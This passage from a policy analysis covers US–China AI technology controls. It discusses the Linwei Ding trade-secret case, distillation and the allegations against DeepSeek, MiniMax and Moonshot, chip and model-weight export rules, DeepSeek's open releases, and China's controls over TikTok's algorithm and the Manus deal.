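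A court sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google nearly $190,000. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. In a purely American case, Anthony Levandowski received a longer sentence of 18 months for stealing Google's self-driving car secrets (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*), but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it.

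ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing against Ding's espionage acquittal. Ding is appealing against his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The sanctions did not depend on the espionage charges, since the 2023 law requires no link to a foreign state. They covered Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities connected with MiraclePlus. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists five measures against each of two MiraclePlus funds, the minimum the law requires. These include freezing the funds' property under American jurisdiction and barring Americans from investing significant sums in them. MiraclePlus had bought 7 per cent of Zhisuan on the standard terms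 it offers every start-up it accepts. Prosecutors had described the incubator as one of Ding's victims, because he allegedly gave it a false reference from a Google vice-president. The sanctions may deter other investors from backing stolen technology, but they also make it harder for MiraclePlus to fund start-ups that had nothing to do with Ding.

### Know-how in a person's head

In 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding whether Google's internal library was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job. He was partly wrong, because a trade secret remains a trade secret even when an employee memorises it. Employees may take their general skill with them, but it can be hard to distinguish from trade secrets.

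Suppose an engineer knows the exact settings that kept one company's training run stable. Those settings can be a trade secret. She has also watched twenty runs fail and learned which early signs matter, and that judgement is part of her skill. A new employer gets both when it hires her. The old company's logs may record her copying a file, but they won't record her using what she knows to reject a bad idea in a meeting in Beijing.

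In California, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, companies generally cannot use non-compete agreements to stop employees from joining a competitor, because state law has made almost all such agreements void since 1872. California's courts also reject the argument that an employee should be barred from joining a rival because she would inevitably use her old employer's secrets there. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge may not forbid someone to take a job, and may attach conditions to it only on evidence that she threatens to misuse secrets, not merely because of what she knows.

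An employer can still forbid current employees from doing competing work, as Google's contract with Ding did. If he had resigned in June 2022 and joined Rongshu with only his general skills, he probably would not have committed a crime.

California's rule against non-compete agreements has benefits that a ban on job changes would remove. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that the rule helps explain why Silicon Valley outgrew Boston's technology industry, because engineers spread know-how as they moved between firms. An American company would also have trouble enforcing a non-compete agreement against someone who moved to China.

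Know-how does not always transfer easily. When Ding was looking for work in China, one company rejected him because he lacked experience with the type of chip it used. Another worried that Google's engineers might struggle elsewhere because its systems were so specialised. At the trial, a defence expert called it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. Unlike the expert, the employers had no reason to help Ding's case, and their doubts suggest that a single engineer with some files is worth less than prosecutors and Ding claimed.

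### How distillation works

A company can also learn from a rival's model without hiring anyone or obtaining a secret file. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, then at Google, named the technique in 2015. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller versions that cost less to run.

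A language model works by giving each possible next word a probability. Suppose the teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra at 90 per cent, Sydney at 8 and Melbourne at 2, while the student gives 50, 40 and 10. Training reduces the cross-entropy

*L* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the teacher's probability for word *i* and *q*ᵢ the student's. Here *L* is about 0.74. It falls to its minimum, about 0.38, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Someone who owns the teacher can use all of these probabilities. An outside customer usually receives only the text, "Canberra", and trains the student to make that answer more likely. This method is less efficient, but it works when the customer has enough good answers.

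The student model does not receive the teacher model's weights, and its developer still needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it.

### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China that DeepSeek was still distilling American models and that people linked to it had bypassed OpenAI's access limits. OpenAI did not publish the number of exchanges involved.

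Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges (about four-fifths of the total) to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three.

If the average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens. That is about 0.2 per cent of the 15 trillion that a developer might use to train a large model from scratch, so these exchanges could not have replaced the companies' own basic training. They could still have been valuable in later training, when developers use a much smaller set of good examples to teach a model to reason, write code or use tools. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its own R1 model to improve several smaller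 models. By that standard, 150,000 exchanges could help with a particular skill, and 13 million is about 16 times the number DeepSeek used.

The figures come from Anthropic's own investigation, and outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to the three companies. Anthropic competes with them and favours stricter chip controls. The number of exchanges also does not measure how much any model improved. In 2025, DeepSeek responded to an earlier accusation by saying that its training data included web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately added such answers. This is plausible because people often post chatbot answers online, but the response concerned an older model and does not address the 2026 allegations.

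Anthropic responded by improving its detection of suspicious use, tightening identity checks and making changes meant to render its answers less useful for training other models. It also shared information with other developers and the authorities. OpenAI had shown users only summaries of its models' reasoning since 2024, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Such measures can also hinder honest customers. A university group testing a model may send many thousands of similar questions and could be mistaken for a distiller, and researchers who study how models reason lose evidence when a company hides the reasoning.

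### Theft, breach of contract or neither

Politicians often call distillation theft, but the legal position is less clear.

| Legal claim | What helps the developer | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | The weights are secret and valuable, and the law counts misrepresentation as an improper means | The developer sends its answers to customers, and the law permits reverse engineering |
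| Copyright infringement | The copying is extensive | American copyright requires a human author |
| Breach of contract | The terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on the answers | The developer must identify the customer and may have to enforce a judgment in China |
| Fraud or unauthorised computer access | The customer used false accounts or ignored a ban | The Supreme Court has read the main computer crime law narrowly |

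The best precedent for calling distillation theft is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals case about a company whose website gave anyone free insurance quotes from its secret database. A competitor had used software to collect millions of quotes. The court held that this could be an improper means of taking the database even though each quote was public. A lawyer for Anthropic could argue that collecting millions of answers from Claude is similar. But the competitor had copied part of the database itself, whereas a distiller ends up with different weights that produce similar behaviour, so it would be hard to say which secret the distiller had taken.

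Breach of contract is the safest description when a customer accepts the terms and then trains a rival model on the answers. Using a false identity strengthens the case for calling it fraud or theft. Distillation is neither a breach nor a theft when a developer uses an open-weight model whose licence allows it. Companies whose models are copied are in an awkward position when they appeal to property rights, because they trained those models on other people's writing, mostly without asking. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement makes moral outrage about copying less persuasive, but it does not excuse anyone who breaks a contract with Anthropic.

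Uncertainty over whether distillation is theft limits what the government can do, because both the 1996 Act and the 2023 sanctions law require a trade secret. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and sanction foreign entities that extract key technical features from closed American models. The bill would let officials act without settling that question. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the White House has accused China of distillation on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some lawyers would go further and treat access to a model as an export, an argument that became important after the order of June 2026.

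### Laboratory security and deterrence

Better security could have stopped Ding in May 2022, but a prosecution could begin only after he had the files. Google already had guards, two-step logins, activity logs and limits on who could open sensitive documents, but Ding needed many of those documents for his job. A security employee testified that Google's monitoring software records about six million uploads and downloads a day. If it wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, staff would have to investigate 600 false alarms a day.

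A company can reduce this problem by letting fewer people see each document and by requiring a second person's approval for large transfers, though both measures slow down research. Model weights are easier to guard because few employees need a copy. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, set out five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. They thought the highest level was not yet achievable and would take years of work, probably with government help. None of these protections stops distillation, because the company has to send out its model's answers to sell them.

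Export licensing would have done little to stop Ding. He was about to get a green card in 2020, and the deemed export rule does not cover technology shared with permanent residents. Excluding Chinese citizens from the project would have stopped him, but it would also have shut out every honest Chinese colleague.

Prosecution deters people who want to keep living in the United States or to travel there. It has less effect on someone who is about to leave for good, since China does not extradite its citizens to the United States. If Ding had flown two days earlier, he would probably never have stood trial. He also had a lot to gain, since MiraclePlus's standard offer of $300,000 for 7 per cent of a start-up valued Zhisuan at about $4.3 million. A year in prison may not deter someone who expects not to be caught. Hackers and distillers who work from China face even less risk of arrest, so the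 United States has to rely on security to stop them, and on sanctions if they need American customers, banks or investors.

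## Controls on chips, engineers and model weights, 2022–2025

Prosecutors can punish an engineer who steals a training method, but they cannot stop a Chinese company from inventing one just as good. The company would still need compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, to use its method. In October 2022 the US government began to restrict compute and the chips that supply it. Officials can count chips, and few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia, an American company, designed most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactured nearly all of the advanced ones, on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands could build. AI chips therefore had few suppliers, mostly in friendly countries, and they had to be physically shipped. These conditions had helped CoCom, but encryption software had never met them.

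Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) traces the policy to a September 2022 speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. Sullivan said that staying a few generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States needed the largest lead it could get in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later BIS required licences to send China advanced chips, computers that contain them and much of the equipment for making them. The rules also covered many foreign products made with American technology.

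BIS had to define advanced chips by numerical thresholds, and Nvidia designed products that stayed just below them. The first were the A800 and then the H800, which exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the versions for other countries. After BIS banned both in October 2023, Nvidia brought out the H20, and in April 2025 BIS required a licence for that too. But in August 2025 the government agreed to license the H20 and, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), it later eased the limits on the stronger H200 while imposing a 25 per cent tariff.

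### Americans at Chinese chip plants

New chipmaking equipment takes months of adjustment before most of the chips on a wafer work, and the supplier's engineers have much of the necessary know-how. The October 2022 rules therefore required a licence for any "US person" who supported the development or production of chips at an advanced Chinese plant. A plant counted as advanced if it made processors of roughly the 14-nanometre generation or newer, or memory chips beyond certain densities. Support included installing or servicing equipment, even if no American item was involved. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), this limit took effect on 12 October, five days after BIS issued the rules.

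BIS used the same kind of power as in an is-informed letter, but said it was informing the public (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), so the notice bound every US person at once. Citizens and permanent residents count as US persons wherever they live. The effect was almost the reverse of the deemed export rule, which limits what foreigners may learn inside the United States. A Chinese-born engineer with a green card could see controlled technology at an American company without a licence, but now needed one to repair an etching machine in Wuhan. Officials had to show only that the work supported production, not what technology the engineer had revealed there.

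Within days, the American suppliers Lam Research and KLA pulled engineers out of YMTC, a memory chip maker in Wuhan, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 senior executives with American citizenship at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. They had to find out whether their work needed a licence, and some had to choose between their job and their citizenship. In October 2023 BIS exempted individuals who worked for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries. ASML's American engineers could then do work in China that the Dutch government allowed, while Americans at Chinese companies remained subject to the restrictions.

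Nobody has measured how much this limit slowed Chinese chipmaking, and its effect would be hard to separate from that of the equipment restrictions, which began in the same week. The loss of experienced engineers probably hurt most at plants that were still installing machines. But the rule covered only Americans, and Chinese companies also employed Taiwanese and South Korean experts. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose co-chief executive was a Taiwanese engineer who had worked at TSMC and Samsung.

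### How better methods make up for scarce chips

A company short of chips can also use them more efficiently. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, examined the code that the Chinese company Tencent released with its language model Hunyuan-Large in November 2024. Tencent's documentation stated that it had trained the model on H20s, which it could then buy legally. The code showed how Tencent had got more out of them:

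- The model consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each piece of text, so a large model needs less calculation.
- Most calculations use 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which can make training up to 2.5 times faster on suitable chips.
- Software splits the model across many chips and lets them exchange data directly, so that they spend less time waiting.

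American companies had published much of this. Google introduced the 16-bit format, and Microsoft wrote DeepSpeed, the free software that Tencent used to split the model. Published software is outside the EAR, so American companies could release tools that made weaker chips more useful even as the United States restricted chip exports.

Gupta and colleagues overstate the case that controls on hardware are futile. They put the H20's performance at three-quarters of that of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. Nvidia's figures for 16-bit arithmetic are 148 trillion operations a second for the H20 and 989 trillion for the H100, a ratio of about 15 per cent. The H20 has more memory, which helps explain why it runs models well, but a company needs many more H20s than H100s to train one. An American company can also use the same software on better hardware.

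A simple calculation shows how far better methods can offset a shortage. Suppose an ability needs *C* units of compute today, and better methods divide that amount by *a* every year. After *t* years it needs *C*/*a*ᵗ. A company with *B* units reaches the ability when the requirement has fallen to *B*. A rival with only *B*/*k* has to wait until it has fallen by a further factor of *k*, which takes

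delay = ln *k* / ln *a* years.

If the rival has a tenth of the compute and methods improve threefold a year, the delay is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. The value of *a* is uncertain, so other values are worth trying.

| Rival's share of the compute | Methods improve 2-fold a year | 3-fold | 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.0 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
| 1/10 | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
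| 1/100 | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |

Cutting the rival's compute from a tenth to a hundredth of the other company's only doubles the delay. The delay is shorter if both companies buy enough chips to quadruple their compute every year, because the rival then progresses through chips as well as methods. The formula becomes ln *k* / ln(4*a*), which gives about 11 months when *k* = 10 and *a* = 3.

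These figures assume that the rival learns of every new method immediately. If it learns of them six months late, the delay grows by six months. If it cannot see others' methods at all, it has to rely on its own discoveries, and the gap keeps widening if those come more slowly than the leader's. Suppose the leader's methods improve threefold a year, the isolated rival's improve twofold, and the rival has a tenth of the compute. The rival would need 3.3 years to match the abilities the leader had when the isolation began. It would reach an ability the leader gained two years into the isolation about 4.5 years after the leader did. Secrecy could therefore matter more than chips in the long run, but only if the rival is worse at research and cannot hire people who know the leader's methods. A rival that makes discoveries faster could eventually catch up.

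### A licence for model weights

Limits on chips do not stop someone from obtaining a finished model and avoiding the cost of training it. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the chip controls to the whole world and created entry 4E091 for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) states in its preamble that advanced models could help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

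The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, this was about twice as many as the largest models of the time had used, so no existing model needed a licence. The rule required a licence to export these weights to any destination, and BIS would normally refuse one if the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and 18 favoured places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. But companies based in those places could receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely and outside China and other embargoed countries. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on controlled American chips.

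Open-weight models were exempt, so a company could potentially avoid the controls by downloading one, training it a little more and keeping the new weights secret. The rule covered such weights only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. For example, if a company added 3 × 10²⁵ operations to an open model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶, the total would be 1.5 × 10²⁶ and the threshold 3.75 × 10²⁵, so the new weights would be exempt. If it added 5 × 10²⁵, the threshold would be 4.25 × 10²⁵ and the weights would need a licence.

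The threshold could also rise, because the entry did not cover a closed model trained with less compute than developers would need to match the best published model. The provision did not require the published model to be American, so it took foreign availability into account, and a Chinese company could loosen the control by releasing a strong enough model. But the threshold depended on the compute needed to match that model, so an efficient Chinese model might not raise it at all.

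Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, a company headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 favoured places did not need a deemed-export licence to show controlled weights to a foreign employee who was permanent and regular. A Chinese engineer on a work visa could therefore handle the weights at an American laboratory. Unlike the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the exemption made it unnecessary to exclude staff by citizenship. It also meant that companies had to rely on their own security against employees like Linwei Ding.

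To guard against theft, the security conditions for approved data centres required operators to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to a model's weights. Stricter rules applied if someone could extract the whole model in six months or less. For a model with a trillion weights, stored in a two-terabyte file, that means a speed of about 127 kilobytes a second or more. The conditions did not stop companies from selling foreign customers access to a model on their servers.

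In May 2025, just before the main requirements were due to take effect, BIS announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. No company ever had to comply. BIS argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The second objection mainly concerned chips. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, counted 120 countries that faced caps on chip imports, including Israel, India and Singapore. BIS dropped the control on weights along with the caps, although it could have kept that control without them. It did not delete the entry itself until November 2026.

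A separate argument against the control is that withholding a model delays only people who cannot get a substitute (Commey 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). In Commey's mathematical model, attackers and defenders both look for a substitute, and each group finds one at a constant rate. In his baseline example, well-equipped attackers take 1.05 years on average and defenders take 1.43. After one year, about 61 per cent of these attackers would have a substitute, but only 50 per cent of defenders would.

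These rates are assumptions, so they do not show that 4E091 would have hurt defenders more than attackers. Commey also notes that withholding can be worthwhile because it may most delay petty criminals, who have few ways to get a substitute. A bank in Brazil could still have used an American model through the developer's servers. The argument is strongest for defenders who need to run the model themselves because their data are confidential.

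### What DeepSeek gave away

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, a week after BIS issued the rule. It published the weights of both, along with detailed papers on how it had trained them. American researchers were learning from a Chinese company through these releases, the reverse of the flow of knowledge that US export controls are meant to stop.

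V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers and compressed the information the model keeps about earlier text, which saves memory when it runs. The model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or one-thirtieth of the threshold in 4E091. V3 still competed with some of the best American models of the time, so its training compute was a poor guide to its ability.

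For R1, DeepSeek used a method it had published in 2024, group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores each of them, for example 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / standard deviation of *r*

where *r*ᵢ is the score of answer *i*. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The older standard method needed a second large model to predict the scores, and leaving it out saves memory and compute. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, soon added DeepSeek's method to its free training software.

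DeepSeek's engineers used American chips and published American research, and OpenAI accused the company of distillation. The $5.6 million that many commentators quoted as the cost of building V3 was the estimated rental cost of the final training run. It excluded the earlier research and failed attempts.

Other Chinese companies released open models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba released more than 100 models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, and that the start-ups Z.ai and Moonshot moved from mixed strategies to more open ones. The paper suggests that American controls encouraged this openness, because a model that anyone can download and adapt is safer to rely on when Washington may cut off access to foreign products.

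The study's main evidence is how often GitHub developers forked (copied) language-model projects around four American policy announcements. Forks rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week in the group identified as Chinese and by 0.012 in the American group. But the researchers inferred location from the time of day, assigning the first 18 hours to China. If the times are in UTC, as GitHub's usually are, the "Chinese" group also includes European working hours and the morning on the American east coast. DeepSeek also released V3 a few weeks after the December 2024 announcement, which would have interested Chinese developers regardless of US policy. The study shows that open models spread as controls tightened, but not that the controls were the cause.

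The evidence that Americans use Chinese models is better. Jin and colleagues found that researchers in the United States and China mentioned these models in papers at similar rates. Authors at American companies also mentioned them, and only modestly favored American models. But Qwen and DeepSeek hardly ever appeared in American patents. Jin and colleagues think patents understate the use of Chinese models because company lawyers prefer not to disclose it. Another possible reason is that most of the popular Chinese models are recent, and patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing.

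Companies also use Chinese models in their products. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report by two Republican committee chairs that cites Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. Such companies like the models because they are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. The chairs consider this a security risk and want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

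### Senator Hawley's bill

Nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that he argued for as "cutting China off from American ingenuity" in his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would have banned exporting AI technology or intellectual property to China, or importing either from there. It would also have barred Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese universities, laboratories and companies, and from investing in Chinese AI companies that supported military-civil fusion or surveillance, or were implicated in human rights abuses.

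The bill applies the criminal penalties of the export control law, so someone who knowingly broke the law by downloading a Chinese model might face up to 20 years in prison. For joint research, it sets fines of up to $1 million for a person and $100 million for a company or university. It also makes such research a crime for which the United States can deport permanent residents. An American professor could still teach a Chinese student but could not write an AI paper with a colleague at Tsinghua. The bill has no exemption for fundamental research.

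Gupta and Reddie (2025) argue in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the act's definition of AI covers nearly all software, because it includes any system that uses computation to collect data or help make decisions. They also found that two pieces of free software behind American AI, PyTorch and vLLM (a popular program for running language models), contain code from engineers at Chinese organisations. An American company would struggle to find all of this code, let alone remove it.

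Some of their other arguments are weaker. They infer that Americans seek out Chinese partners more often because 19 per cent of American AI papers have a Chinese co-author, while 10 per cent of Chinese papers have an American one. But both percentages count the same joint papers, so the difference means only that China publishes almost twice as many papers. They also describe the investment provision as a ban on all AI investment in China, but it covers only companies with the military, surveillance or human rights links described above.

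Hawley's export ban at least fits the familiar argument that a rival should not profit from American research. The import ban is much harder to defend because it would deny Americans methods and models that Chinese companies give away. A Chinese model might contain hidden flaws or political censorship, but the government could keep such models out of sensitive systems without threatening researchers with prison. The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and Congress has not passed it.

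### How much the controls have slowed China

Defenders of the chip controls say critics judge them by the wrong standard. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), states that the controls were meant to delay and weaken Chinese AI, not prevent it. Chinese founders have named chips, rather than money or engineers, as their main constraint. FDD adds that smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches at high prices, which makes it hard to assemble the thousands of matching chips that a large training run needs.

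DeepSeek's success does not refute this, because the company trained V3 on H800s, which a gap in the first set of rules let Nvidia sell to China legally until October 2023. But it is still evidence that officials cannot write rules without such gaps.

ITIF accepts that the Chinese military should not get advanced chips, but argues that the controls cost American companies sales that pay for research and push Chinese customers towards Huawei. Nvidia reported that the restriction on the H20 had cost it $5.5 billion. The FDD replies that China had been trying to make its own chips since at least 2014. Both can be right, since a government may want local chips for years before its companies have a reason to buy them. The state chip fund raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 (47 per cent more) and 344 billion in 2024 (a further 69 per cent), which fits a long-standing policy that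 American pressure may have sped up.

The two think tanks agree on restricting chipmaking equipment. ITIF praises the joint restrictions with Japan and the Netherlands because a few enormous machines are easier to stop than the chips they produce. Chatham House doubts that any one chokepoint will last and also wants limits on cloud access to models. Better algorithms reduce the need for chips, but they do so for everyone, so a company with more chips keeps an advantage.

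Estimates from late 2026 suggest that the delay is short. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. These estimates compare only released models. The leading American laboratories also have stronger unreleased ones, so the full gap is probably longer.

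The gap in compute is much larger. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. If Chinese developers had 7 per cent of US developers' compute and methods improved threefold a year, the formula above would put them about 2.4 years behind. If both sides also quadrupled their compute every year, the lag would be about 13 months. The measured gap is only three to seven months.

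Part of the difference may come from an error in the comparison, because a company can train across several sites or rent chips abroad, and its largest data centre may not be used for just one model. Chinese developers may also have better methods than their American competitors, or gain abilities through distillation. Nobody has worked out how much each of these contributes, and the answer matters for policy. Stricter rules on cloud rental would lengthen the gap if Chinese companies depend on rented American chips, and better account checks would help against distillation. If the main reason is better Chinese methods, American export controls cannot take them away.

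## China's limits on its own algorithms, companies and researchers

By 2020 some of the most valuable AI knowledge was already in China and American companies wanted to buy it, although American export controls are based on the assumption that such knowledge flows towards China. Since then the Chinese government has restricted the export of recommendation algorithms and blocked the sale of an AI company to Meta. According to press reports, it also makes some AI researchers ask permission before they travel.

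### The export catalogue and the law of 2020

Since 2001 China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with official permission. Steptoe's *China updates its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export* explains that the catalogue is separate from China's lists for weapons of mass destruction and their missiles, and covers technology the government wants to control for other reasons, from national security to environmental protection. On 28 August 2020 two ministries revised the catalogue for the first time since 2008. According to Baker McKenzie, they added 23 entries to the restricted list and changed the details of 21 others. The newly restricted technologies included interfaces for talking to AI systems and, in the translation of White & Case's *China expands export controls*, "personalized information recommendation services"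 based on data analysis.

A recommendation algorithm uses what people have watched, liked or skipped to predict what will hold their attention next. ByteDance, a Beijing company, had built its video app TikTok around one. That same month, the US government ordered the company to sell TikTok's American business. CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog* notes that China's state news agency linked two of the additions to TikTok. The state broadcaster CGTN (2020) reported that a commerce ministry spokesman denied the list targeted any particular firm. The timing makes his denial hard to believe, even though most of the revision concerned other technologies.

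The entry names a kind of service and sets no technical threshold, so on its face it covers an online bookshop's recommendations as well as TikTok's feed. American companies had warned BIS against this sort of entry. But the catalogue does not restrict all AI. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, notes that the current version covers speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interfaces only if they are specially designed for Chinese or China's minority languages.

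China's legislature passed the Export Control Law on 17 October 2020. Freshfields' *China publishes Export Control Law and establishes a unified export control regime* (2020) calls it the country's first comprehensive export control law and compares some of its mechanisms to American ones. The law covers military, nuclear and dual-use items, including technical data about them. In Covington & Burling's translation, "export control" applies to transfers out of China and also to Chinese citizens or organisations supplying controlled items to foreigners. The second part doesn't specify a location, so on a plain reading, a Chinese engineer in California who explains a controlled Chinese design to an American colleague is exporting it. If the colleague shares controlled American technology in return, that is a deemed export to China.

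The catalogue rests on separate trade regulations, so it was these, rather than the better-known law, that gave Beijing a say over TikTok.

### Who controls TikTok's algorithm

The 2020 sale never happened. In 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or lose the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. The law also barred ByteDance and the sold business from cooperating on the recommendation algorithm after a sale. Even if the United States forced ByteDance to sell the app, China could refuse to let the algorithm go with it.

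In January 2026 a joint venture took over TikTok's American business. American investors hold a majority and ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, according to Chambers. ByteDance also kept ownership of the algorithm. Chinese officials had described the plan in September 2025 as a licence to use the algorithm and other intellectual property, which let them approve an export without approving a sale. The joint venture runs the algorithm for American users on servers owned by Oracle, one of its investors, and said it would retrain, test and update the algorithm on American users' data.

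Retraining replaces some parts of a recommendation system and leaves others alone. Suppose the system ranks each video by this formula:

score = 0.7 × (chance that the viewer finishes it) + 0.3 × (chance that the viewer shares it)

A trained model estimates the two chances. Retraining it from scratch on American data would remove any bias it had learned elsewhere, but would not change the 0.7 and the 0.3, or any line of code that lowers the score of videos on a certain subject. Someone would have to read the source code to find such a line.

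The parties did not publish the licence when they announced the venture, so outsiders could not judge how much ByteDance may still do under it. President Trump had already declared that the plan satisfied the 2024 law, though a continuing licence looks much like the cooperation that Congress wanted to end. The Chinese export control did not stop Americans from using the algorithm, but it probably helped ByteDance keep ownership of it.

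### Manus between two governments

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans a task and uses tools such as a web browser to carry it out. Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company, developed the early version, and the product came out in March 2025. That spring, the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the business.

Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported that the US Treasury then asked Benchmark whether the new outbound investment rule covered the deal. Benchmark's lawyers had advised that it did not, arguing that Manus was a "wrapper", a product built on other companies' models. Manus used Anthropic's Claude and models from Alibaba, some of which it had only fine-tuned. This argument was reasonable under the 2025 rule, though the Treasury's October 2026 proposal would also cover agent software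 that runs on someone else's model. The lawyers also argued that Manus was not really Chinese, because its parent was a Cayman Islands company with staff in several countries. That was less convincing, because BISI's *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control* reports that Manus had 120 people in China until July 2025, when it moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut the Chinese team to 40.

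On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta, for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Ten days later China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with the rules on technology exports, data transfers and investment. On 27 April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. The one-line announcement of the ban did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

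China's apparent basis for intervening in an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one was its investment law, which covers foreign investment in China made "directly or indirectly". Chambers reads the decision's reference to the "Manus project" as a sign that officials treated it as a single project that began in Beijing, whatever company later owned it. Officials gave no reasons, and the law allows no appeal. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, infers that officials feared losing technology, data and skilled staff, and wanted to stop other founders from escaping review by moving to Singapore.

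Trivium China's *Beijing pulls a new lever* (2026) notes that Beijing had never publicly used this review before and chose it over export controls. An export case would have been harder to make because officials would have had to name a controlled technology that left China, and the catalogue's AI entry is narrow. Manus's own contribution was largely software that assigns each step of a task to a model, and it is unclear whether any entry covers that. American officials had faced the same difficulty with algorithms.

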